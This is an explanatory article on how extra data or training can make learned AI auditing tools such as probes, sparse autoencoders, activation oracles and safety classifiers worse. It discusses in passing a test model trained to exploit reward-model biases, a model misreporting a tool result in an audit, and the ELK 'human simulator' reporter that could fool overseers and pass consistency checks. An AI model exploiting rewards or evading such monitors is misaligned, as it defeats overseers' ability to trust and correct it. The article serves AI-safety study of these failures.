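# When More Data or Training Makes a Learned Auditing Tool Worse

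## What is a learned auditing tool, and what can "worse with more training" mean?

A learned auditing tool is a trained model, or a trained component of one, that people use to find out what another AI system represents, intends or does, or to judge that system's outputs. Most of the audited systems are large language models. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Learned tools are useful because activations contain a lot of information about what the model is doing that people can't read directly, and because there are far too many outputs for people to judge one by one.

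Every such tool has a training objective, the quantity that training lowers or raises, such as disagreement with a set of labels. The auditor cares about a different quantity, the target metric, such as the share of the tool's claims that are true. More data and longer training often improve both, but in some documented cases the training objective keeps improving while the target metric stops improving or gets worse.

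### The tools, and what training asks of them

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models. Training lowers the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe's predicted probabilities move away from the training labels, but Google wants a low error rate on live traffic, with false alarms on harmless requests counting most heavily. Live traffic includes very long prompts, which the team mostly left out of training because of the cost. Standard probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

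Safety classifiers do a similar job but usually read the text itself, and many are fine-tuned language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The system is trained to predict the labels on a prepared set of conversations, many of them synthetic. The operator wants it to stop attacks that nobody has written yet, while refusing as few as one ordinary conversation in a thousand.

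A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation x into a list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as a sum of the few dictionary entries, or features, with nonzero values in z. Training lowers the reconstruction error while keeping z sparse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used SAE features. The model had reported 491 as the answer to an arithmetic problem although a rigged calculation tool had returned 492, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the model called the tool.

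Auditors want each feature to match something the model represents, but low reconstruction error does not guarantee this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built synthetic activations from features they had chosen. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of those features.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. In a research post on the method, Anthropic applied oracles to a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and asked them what the word was. Oracles are trained on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the target model had received, whether a text is positive in tone, and which words came before or after. Training brings the oracle's answers closer to the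 known ones. But the auditor wants to know what the target model represents, and an oracle can answer correctly without reporting that. Suppose the target has registered several clues about a user but has never concluded that the user is Irish. A capable oracle may draw that conclusion itself. At worst, the oracle confabulates, meaning it makes a specific claim that nothing in its input supports.

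A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that describes activations without needing questions. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from z alone. Training lowers the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a tool that always outputs the average activation. In the Opus 4.6 audit, NLA texts repeatedly mentioned Russian when the model was about to answer an English prompt in Russian, which led the auditors to a batch of malformed training data.

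The NLA loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even legible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start by first training them on ordinary summaries. In early experiments without this step, some runs drifted into garbled text while FVE went up.

Reward models are trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs. Developers use the scores to train a language model further, and can also use them to sort outputs in bulk. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, but users want them to reflect quality. Anthropic has a test model for auditing exercises that illustrates the difference. It was trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious paper listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained further to exploit most of them. The biases are invented, but a reward model that had picked up a similar one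 from its data would give high scores to the wrong outputs.

### Four meanings of "more"

An auditor who wants a better tool can gather more examples of the same kind. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference run on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at the small budgets, but the features often had no close match in the reference dictionary. In one configuration, 2% of features had a close match at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million. The team held the number of optimisation steps fixed, whereas most SAE training streams fresh data, so more examples ordinarily means more steps.

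Making more passes over the same examples is a separate intervention. Its well-known risk is that the tool memorises chance features of the sample, but this does not always happen. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 passes over the training set and saw at most mild overfitting on their validation sets.

Examples can also come from a new source. Auditors look for new sources for deception probes because these probes pick up spurious correlations in their training sets, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The paper also says that AI companies would like to flag real deception without flagging harmless role-play. *Telling FIBS* (2026) addresses this problem with a much more varied collection of falsehoods. For activation oracles, Anthropic found that more data and more varied data both helped across four models.

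More training can also mean training further from an existing checkpoint, a saved state of the tool, possibly with a new objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA verbalizers from four points in their training and fine-tuned each into an activation oracle. Later checkpoints did not reliably make better oracles, and the warm-start checkpoint sometimes made a better one than checkpoints with more NLA training.

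### Getting worse and staying flat

Extra training that leaves a tool no better wastes money, but if it makes the tool worse, an auditor who picks the latest checkpoint may be misled. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe trained on another classifier's scores stopped improving after about a quarter of the available data. Studies of NLAs have found both patterns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level through training in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported claims and writing defects became more common in three open models as reconstruction improved. The same texts also became more useful to a reader who had to answer questions about the source, so whether those NLAs got worse depends on which metric the auditor uses.

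A score may also fall because the metric is flawed. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced the standard set of tests for SAEs, reported that gains on the usual proxy measures do not reliably improve practical performance. Chanin (2026) audited those tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of them, which measure the effect of deleting selected features, gave lower scores at some settings the longer an SAE had trained. Chanin attributes this to problems with the tests, and one of the two also conflicted with the known right answer on synthetic data at some settings. Both tests are among the metrics on which Ghosh and colleagues saw no steady gain from more data, so that part of their result is weaker evidence about SAEs than their reproducibility figures are.

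### Comparing the loss at two solutions

Suppose the metric is sound and the tool is still bad. Let L(θ) be the training objective at parameter setting θ, with lower values better. Let θ̂ be the setting that training produced, and let θ* be an intended solution, a setting at which the tool does what the auditor wants. Much of the diagnosis depends on whether L(θ̂) or L(θ*) is lower.

If L(θ*) is lower than L(θ̂), the objective ranks the two correctly and training failed to reach the better one. This is undertraining, and more data, more steps or a better optimiser should fix it. More steps alone may not be enough, because training can settle in a basin, a region of parameter settings from which it keeps arriving at the same kind of solution. Escaping the basin then takes a different starting point or a different optimiser.

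If L(θ*) is higher, the objective is misspecified, meaning that some unwanted solution satisfies it better than the intended one does. Better optimisation then leads away from what the auditor wants. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. They may also carry information from the doctor's examination that the skin in the photograph does not show, in which case a classifier that ignored them would score worse in training.

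If the two values are about equal, the objective is underdetermined, and the starting point or chance determines which solution training produces. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, constructed an exact tie. A language model plays a game in which it should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. On ally trials, "the true bit" and "the answer the game prescribes" are the same label, so a probe fitted on those trials has the same training loss under either reading. Jayabahu then scored such probes as truth detectors on rival trials using AUROC, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The probes averaged 0.006 for one trained model and reached 0.815 and 0.969 for two others.

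NLAs come close to a similar tie. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports two NLAs for the same small model, one with a normal warm start and one warm-started on deliberately false texts. They ended at an FVE of 0.70 and 0.68, but by judges' scores, 7.6% of the claims were plausible in one and 0.7% in the other. Neither is an intended solution, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, their losses were almost the same despite the tenfold difference in plausibility.

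The idea comes from old engineering advice. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a Stanford lecture, Ng imagines a spam filter that wrongly discards 2% of legitimate mail and a rival method that discards only 0.01%. The engineer prefers the first filter because it is faster. Ng advises computing the first filter's objective at the rival's parameters. If they score better than the first filter's parameters, the optimiser is at fault; otherwise, the objective is. The better solution need not be perfect. *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) uses a human pilot's landing to check the reward function of a helicopter controller. Ng counts a tie against the objective, which is reasonable when deciding what to fix. D'Amour and colleagues give a reason to treat ties as a separate case. Models trained identically except for the random seed should share the same defect if the objective is misspecified,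 but they differ if it is underdetermined. An auditor seldom has a better solution θ* to compare against, and the practical problem of making the comparison without one is left for later.

Two more explanations remain, and both appear in the decomposition of error that Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, set out:

E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

Here E is how far the tool's expected loss on fresh data exceeds the lowest possible. E_opt is the part due to stopping short of the best fit to the training sample. E_est, the estimation error, comes from having too little data to find the best solution. When it is large, θ* can have a higher loss than θ̂ on the training examples but a lower loss on fresh ones, so an auditor who looks only at the training set will wrongly blame the objective. E_app, the approximation error, arises when the tool is too small to express a good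 solution. For example, a linear probe that averages its score over every token has trouble detecting one harmful sentence in a long prompt. In that case there may be no θ* among the available settings. All three terms measure excess loss, so they can all be zero even when the objective is misspecified.

### What a training curve leaves open

The figures below are invented. They describe an imaginary tool that puts activations into words, at four checkpoints.

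| Checkpoint (invented) | Examples processed | Training loss | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.62 | 41% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.48 | 55% |
| 3 | 40,000 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 0.33 | 52% |

Several explanations fit this result. The objective may be misspecified, so that the tool first learned what truth and low loss have in common, and then found ways to lower the loss with false claims. The last 40,000 examples may have been repeats, in which case the tool may have begun to memorise them, and the loss on fresh examples may have risen. The objective may hardly distinguish true texts from false ones, and another random seed might have ended at 65%. The tool may be undertrained and partway to a solution with lower loss and more accurate claims. It may be too small, and have lost some accurate descriptions to make room for others that lower the loss more. The difference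 of nine percentage points could also be noise in whatever judged the claims.

Real curves can look much like this one. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder that compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and a language model that predicts upcoming text from the list. The prediction loss fell steadily, but between 36 and 72 million tokens the concepts stopped becoming easier to interpret and covered fewer of the user attributes tested. Nearly a third of the concepts were dead by then, meaning they no longer activated on any token. Adding a loss term that nudges dead concepts back into use kept over 90% of them alive. Interpretability and coverage then rose again with more data, though they began to level off past 100 million tokens.

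The repair alone does not show what the fault was. The extra term changes the objective, which suggests that the original objective was misspecified. But the term may equally have helped the optimiser, since a concept that never activates receives no correction from the prediction loss and cannot recover without help. Comparing the two encoders' prediction loss on fresh text, without the extra term, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the repaired encoder has the lower loss, the original run was undertrained.

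## Can more data or training hurt when the objective is right?

More examples or more training steps can make a tool worse even if the intended solution minimizes its objective on fresh data. The cause is then the particular sample the tool learned from, or its starting parameters. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in linear regression, image classifiers and language models, and only recently in probes.

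### Linear regression near the point of perfect fit

Suppose each example has d independent features with the same variance, and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The tool has to recover the weights, and its objective is the squared error on the labels. This objective is right because the true weights minimize this error on fresh data.

When linear regression has fewer examples (n) than features (d), infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that as n grows, this solution's error on new data falls, rises to a peak at n = d, and then falls again. This pattern is called sample-wise double descent. In the paper's simulation with 1,000 features, the peak came at 1,000 examples.

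Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact error for Gaussian features. If the true weight vector has length 1 and the noise has variance s, the excess squared error on fresh data is

(1 − n/d) + s·n/(d − n − 1) when n < d − 1

s·d/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1

and it is infinite in between. The term 1 − n/d is the part of the signal that the examples have not yet revealed, and it shrinks with every new example. The terms containing s measure the damage from fitting noise. With 100 features and s = 0.25, the excess error is about 0.76 at 50 examples, 2.6 at 90 and 0.25 at 200. A tool that ignored the features and always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1, so between 75 and 125 examples the regression does worse than that. It needs about 135 examples to get back to where it was at 50. The training error gives no warning, because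 it is zero all the way up to 100 examples.

The peak is near n = d because fitting noisy labels exactly takes large weights there. With 90 examples in 100 dimensions, about 90% of a new example's squared length lies in directions that the earlier examples already cover. The solution must still fit the new label exactly, including its noise, and it can do so only by changing the weights in the remaining directions. The new example has only a small component in those directions, so fitting even a little noise takes a large weight, which distorts predictions on fresh examples. With far fewer examples, small weights are enough to fit the noise, and with far more, an exact fit is impossible and the noise averages out.

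This matters for probes because activations in large language models have thousands of entries, and an auditor may have a similar number of labelled examples. For an activation with 4,096 entries and the same noise as before, the formula gives an excess error of 0.75 with 2,000 examples and more than 10 with 4,000. Real probes won't follow these numbers exactly, because most minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, and activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) showed in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that when variance is uneven, the error also depends on how the true weights line up with the high-variance directions.

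A ridge penalty fixes this by adding λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the training objective. Let γ measure how strongly the examples vary along a given direction. The unpenalized solution multiplies the noise in that direction by 1/γ, and the penalty changes this multiplier to γ/(γ² + λ). With λ = 25, the multiplier falls from 2 to 0.02 for a poorly covered direction with γ = 0.5, but only from 0.1 to 0.08 for a well covered direction with γ = 10.

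Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that with isotropic Gaussian features (independent and equal in variance, as above) and the best λ, the expected error never rises as training examples are added. The best λ is d·s divided by the squared length of the true weight vector. In the running example, the best λ is 25 for any number of training examples. The ridge column below is calculated from their formula with a standard approximation for large d.

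| Examples (100 features, s = 0.25) | Excess error without a penalty | Excess error with λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The guarantee has limits, because the same paper constructs a non-Gaussian case, with more noise on some examples than on others, in which even tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data. The best penalty also depends on the features. Hastie and colleagues describe a setting where many features reflect a few hidden factors and the best penalty can be close to zero. They also show that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others, finds the best penalty when the dataset is large. An auditor who plots a probe's error against the number of examples should therefore tune the penalty again at each size. If this removes a rise in error, the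 probe needed regularisation and the objective was sound. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty, which is relevant to reward models that overfit after one pass over their data.

### Synthetic examples for a probe with few real ones

An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and only three bad ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well probes work when positive examples are scarce. The probes had to detect spam emails from the activations of Google's open model Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers by Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave each probe 1 to 150 positive examples, and either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed set (1,750 emails or 340 honest answers). They scored the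 probes on balanced test sets by AUROC and by recall, the share of positives a probe catches when it raises false alarms on 1% of negatives.

Extra negatives helped when positives were scarce. With 1 to 10 positives, the large set of negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, compared with balanced training. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain nearly disappeared. On text messages, a kind of data the spam probes had not been trained on, the extra negatives lowered recall by 0.031 with few positives and by 0.059 with more.

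Tyagi and Heimersheim then had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, write additional spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At 10 and 20 times the original number, performance fell, especially when there were very few real emails. They suggest that the probes were starting to overfit to GPT-4o-mini's style. Although they prompted the model for varied emails and used a script to remove exact duplicates, some of the generated emails were still very similar to each other.

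The effect depended on the type of probe. Cosine-similarity probes, which compare an activation with the average positive and the average negative, lost the most performance. At 20 times the original number of positives, 95% of them are synthetic, so the average positive is based almost entirely on spam generated by GPT-4o-mini. Linear probes improved moderately and then levelled off. Probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at 10 and 20 times the original number.

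Every synthetic email in this experiment was spam, so a probe that recognised GPT-4o-mini's style would have classified nearly all the positives correctly. With enough synthetic data, the training objective itself may reward the wrong feature. Adding synthetic emails that are not spam would test this explanation, since style would no longer predict the label.

The results directly support one fix, which is to stop early. A factor of two was best for the top five probes, and a factor of three was best for the average of all 13 designs. Beyond that, new kinds of example help more than further variations on the same few. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three monitoring tasks on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive and half negative. For any single kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples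 of that kind were typically enough for half of the total improvement. How well training on one kind carried over to others depended on the task. A probe for high-stakes situations trained on one kind scored 0.98 AUROC on the other kinds. A probe that checks whether a reply follows the user's instructions scored only 0.80, and for that task a mixed training set had to be about five times as large as a set of the right kind alone.

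An auditor can run the same transfer test on generated data before generating more. But the auditor must first list the relevant kinds, which is hard to do from three examples of misbehaviour.

### Continuing from an earlier version

Data for a tool in use often arrive in batches, and continuing to train the current version takes less compute than starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that continuing can make a model less accurate on new data. They trained an 18-layer image classifier to convergence on half of their training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and then continued on all of them. They also trained the same network on all the images from random weights. Both versions fitted the training images equally well, but on held-out images the fresh network was right 56.2% of the time and the continued one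 51.7%. With Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, the figures were 78.0% and 74.4%. When the researchers supplied images 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

A network in this position is worse than it could have been with the same data, though not necessarily worse than it was before the new data was added. An auditor who only compares successive versions will miss this shortfall.

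Ash and Adams tried penalizing large weights, which helped both networks but didn't close the gap between them. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size did close it, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch and ended with weights that bore little relation to the starting ones. Switching to the full dataset earlier didn't solve the problem either, because a few passes over the first half were enough to do damage. Logistic regression lost less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10, because its loss surface is convex and training can't get stuck in a worse minimum. A linear probe can therefore continue training from old weights with little risk, but a safety classifier or activation oracle is a deep network, so doing the same may hurt it.

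Part of the cause may be that the network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients and the new images dominate the updates. Ash and Adams propose a repair called shrink and perturb, which multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round. Shrinking makes the network less confident while mostly preserving its predictions, so old and new images produce gradients of similar size. With a factor of 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of one trained from scratch in much less time.

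*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) later confirmed the basic result by repeating the half-then-all experiment with several networks. Weight penalties removed the harm in most of the small networks but made no difference in VGG-16, a larger image classifier. Shrink and perturb worked on VGG-16, and the paper's own method of scaling weights down worked better.

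Researchers now usually treat the effect as a form of plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects plasticity loss to growing weights, which make each update smaller relative to the weights. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes it mathematically as gradient descent entering a region of parameter space that it cannot leave. A dead dictionary entry in a sparse autoencoder is a simple example.

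Language models can lose plasticity too, though it takes a lot of training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. The smallest models began to learn it more slowly after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. The largest model first became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese, and declined only much later. Plasticity loss also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant, so it does not require abrupt changes in the data.

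These results are not a reason to avoid fine-tuning a pretrained model into an auditing tool. When Ash and Adams moved a network to a different and smaller dataset, starting from the old weights often helped, and usually became a disadvantage only as the new dataset grew. Repeatedly updating the same tool is riskier. Occasionally retraining from the original starting weights on all the data collected so far will show how much accuracy the tool has lost through the updates.

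### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) interprets the result of Ash and Adams as a sign that the network was trapped in a basin that generalises poorly. Researchers usually look for such basins by measuring the loss along the straight line between two trained networks with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, at (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for t from 0 to 1. A rise in the loss partway along the line is called a barrier. If there is no barrier, the networks are linearly connected, and researchers usually say they share a basin.

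Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, used this idea to study shortcuts. They added a small box to some CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 clean images without boxes, as a developer might after discovering the problem, and tested them on altered images. The table gives the results for networks whose original training set had the box in 80% of its images.

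| Accuracy on | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 69.9% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Images with the box in a random position | 15.7% | 37.6% | 69.5% |
| Wrong image, box in the position for the right class | 90.9% | 63.6% | 9.7% |

The three networks are almost equally good on clean images. But after ordinary fine-tuning, a network still follows the box whenever there is one, even if the picture shows something else. The clean images never contained a box, so keeping the shortcut did not increase the training loss. Whether a network has the shortcut after fine-tuning therefore depends on its earlier training, and more such images would not change that.

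At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks usually remained linearly connected to the originals and responded similarly to the altered images. A large learning rate could move a network out of the basin and remove the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues warn that this is also likely to destroy much of the useful learning in the network, so that fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch. They conjecture that two networks with a barrier between them always rely on different features, and prove it for a simplified case. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that two networks rely on the same features, because networks that use different features can sometimes be linearly connected.

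The paper's own repair, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss on clean images. One raises the loss partway along the line between the new network's weights and the old network's, which forces the new network into a different basin. The other pulls together the network's average internal representations of each class with and without the box. The repair worked very well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100. When the original CIFAR-100 training had included the cue in 90% of images, the repaired network still followed the cue 46% of the time when it was paired with the wrong picture. The method also requires the developer to know what the shortcut is and to have examples with and without it. Such a developer could also train on examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, so that the ordinary loss penalises the shortcut directly.

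Recent work suggests that fine-tuned language models seldom leave their original basin. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for averaging the weights of several models, reports that models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint typically stay in the same one. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The barriers grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration. An auditing tool with a bad starting point may therefore keep its faults through a great deal of further training. The two NLAs that differed tenfold in plausibility after different warm starts may be an example, but one would have to measure the loss between them to know.

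### Base models that become harder to fine-tune

Activation oracles, NLAs and many safety classifiers begin as general language models, and a better language model does not always make a better fine-tuned one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model improved steadily throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse than the version with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not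 see it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as amount of data. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so the noisy model improved too. Later the sensitivity grew faster, and the noisy model got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped curve.

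They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². But it also makes the network more sensitive to noise later added to its weights, which raises the noisy network's loss by about 2dvσ, where d is the network's width and v is the variance of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dv, the increase outweighs the reduction, so learning another feature still improves the base model but makes any version of it with altered weights worse.

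Two follow-up papers implicate the learning rate, which pretraining runs normally lower towards the end. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures how much small random changes to the weights alter the predictions of five language models at different checkpoints, and attributes the rise in sensitivity to the falling learning rate. In SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning changed the internal representations by a constant amount until the learning rate began to fall, and by much more afterwards. The length of training probably matters too, since Springer and colleagues found the effect in models whose learning rates had all gone to zero. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models forgot less for a given amount of new learning if pretraining used larger learning rates, a shorter final period of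 lowering them, or an optimiser that looks for solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights.

Only the developer of the base model can apply those repairs. An auditor working with a finished model can instead fine-tune it with a lower learning rate or a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Springer and colleagues found that a lower learning rate can delay or reduce the harm, but that the model sometimes learns the new task less well as a result.

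If the developer has published intermediate checkpoints, the auditor can also build the tool from several of them, tune the learning rate for each, and keep the one that does best on the target metric. The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made from successive NLA checkpoints did not reliably improve with later checkpoints. Growing sensitivity is one possible reason, and an easy way to test this would be to add the same amount of noise to each checkpoint and compare how much performance drops.

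## When will no amount of the same data help?

A ridge penalty or fresh starting weights can fix a tool whose objective is right, but not one whose objective is misspecified or underdetermined. In that case, more examples of the same kind do not change the ranking of solutions, and they can make the wrong choice more certain.

### Labels with predictable mistakes

Suppose a reviewer labels pieces of code as safe or unsafe and gets 95% of them right. The other 5% all contain the same kind of flaw, which the reviewer never notices. A tool that labels every piece correctly will match 95% of the reviewer's labels, but a tool that predicts what the reviewer would say will match all of them.

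The second tool's advantage grows in proportion to the number of examples. The truthful tool disagrees with 5 labels out of 100, or 500 out of 10,000. Even if it hedges by giving each of its answers a probability of 95%, its average cross-entropy per example is

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

while the other tool's loss can approach zero. Over n examples the gap is about 0.2n. Now suppose that something in the training procedure favours the truthful tool, such as a penalty on complex solutions, and that this head start is worth 100 units of total loss. The truthful tool then comes out ahead with up to about 500 examples, and the tool that predicts the reviewer comes out ahead with any larger number.

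More data does help when the reviewer's mistakes are random. If the reviewer mislabels 5% of the code by accident, nothing in the code predicts which labels are wrong. The truthful tool therefore has the lowest expected loss on fresh examples, and the mistakes average out as the data grow, like the noise in the linear regression example.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared systematic and random label errors directly. They trained "supervisor" probes on a language model's activations on science questions, letting them use only some of the entries in each activation. They then trained "student" probes, which could use more entries, on about 13,000 of a supervisor's answers. The students could copy the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and they were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead made equally accurate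 labels by randomly flipping correct ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third test, the researchers added random flips to the answers of a supervisor that used 300 entries. The students recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

A held-out test set won't reveal a reviewer's blind spot if that reviewer labelled both the test set and the training data. The tool's measured accuracy will keep rising as the tool learns the blind spot.

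### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known analysis of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

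The auditor therefore trains a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The training data come from simple situations in which people can be sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do well on this data: a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. They disagree only when something has happened that people can't detect, which is when the auditor most needs the reporter.

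If the labels contain any systematic mistake, the human simulator can copy it and reach a lower loss than the other reporter, so the objective is misspecified. If the labels are perfect, the objective is underdetermined because the two reporters give identical answers in training, and more simple situations would add the same loss to both.

Christiano and colleagues think the label mistakes are the easier problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how that person might be wrong. An auditor could also find the few examples that most influence the reporter and relabel or discard them. But the labels must be highly accurate, and more so for larger datasets. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, the error rate should be well below 1 in 10,000. With a billion examples,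 it might have to be below 1 in a billion.

The first proposal for breaking the tie that remains with perfect labels is better data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who checks every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach the labellers more about the world, but training might still give the predictor knowledge that no practical amount of teaching could pass on. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best, but that model might have no concept corresponding to "diamond", and then they could no longer answer the question.

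The report then describes penalties that might favour the direct translator even when the answers are the same, and gives a counterexample to each.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, and the translator needs only a mapping between concepts | With a very large predictor, the mapping may be the more complex of the two |
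| Computation time | The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Simulating a person may be quick on the training questions, and translating from a huge predictor slow |
| Relying on late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished video | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor, and the simulator needs only its video | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
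| Inconsistent answers across situations | The simulator reports obvious tampering but denies hidden tampering in a nearly identical case | A reporter can learn to give answers that pass the checks |

The Alignment Research Center later invited outside proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video.

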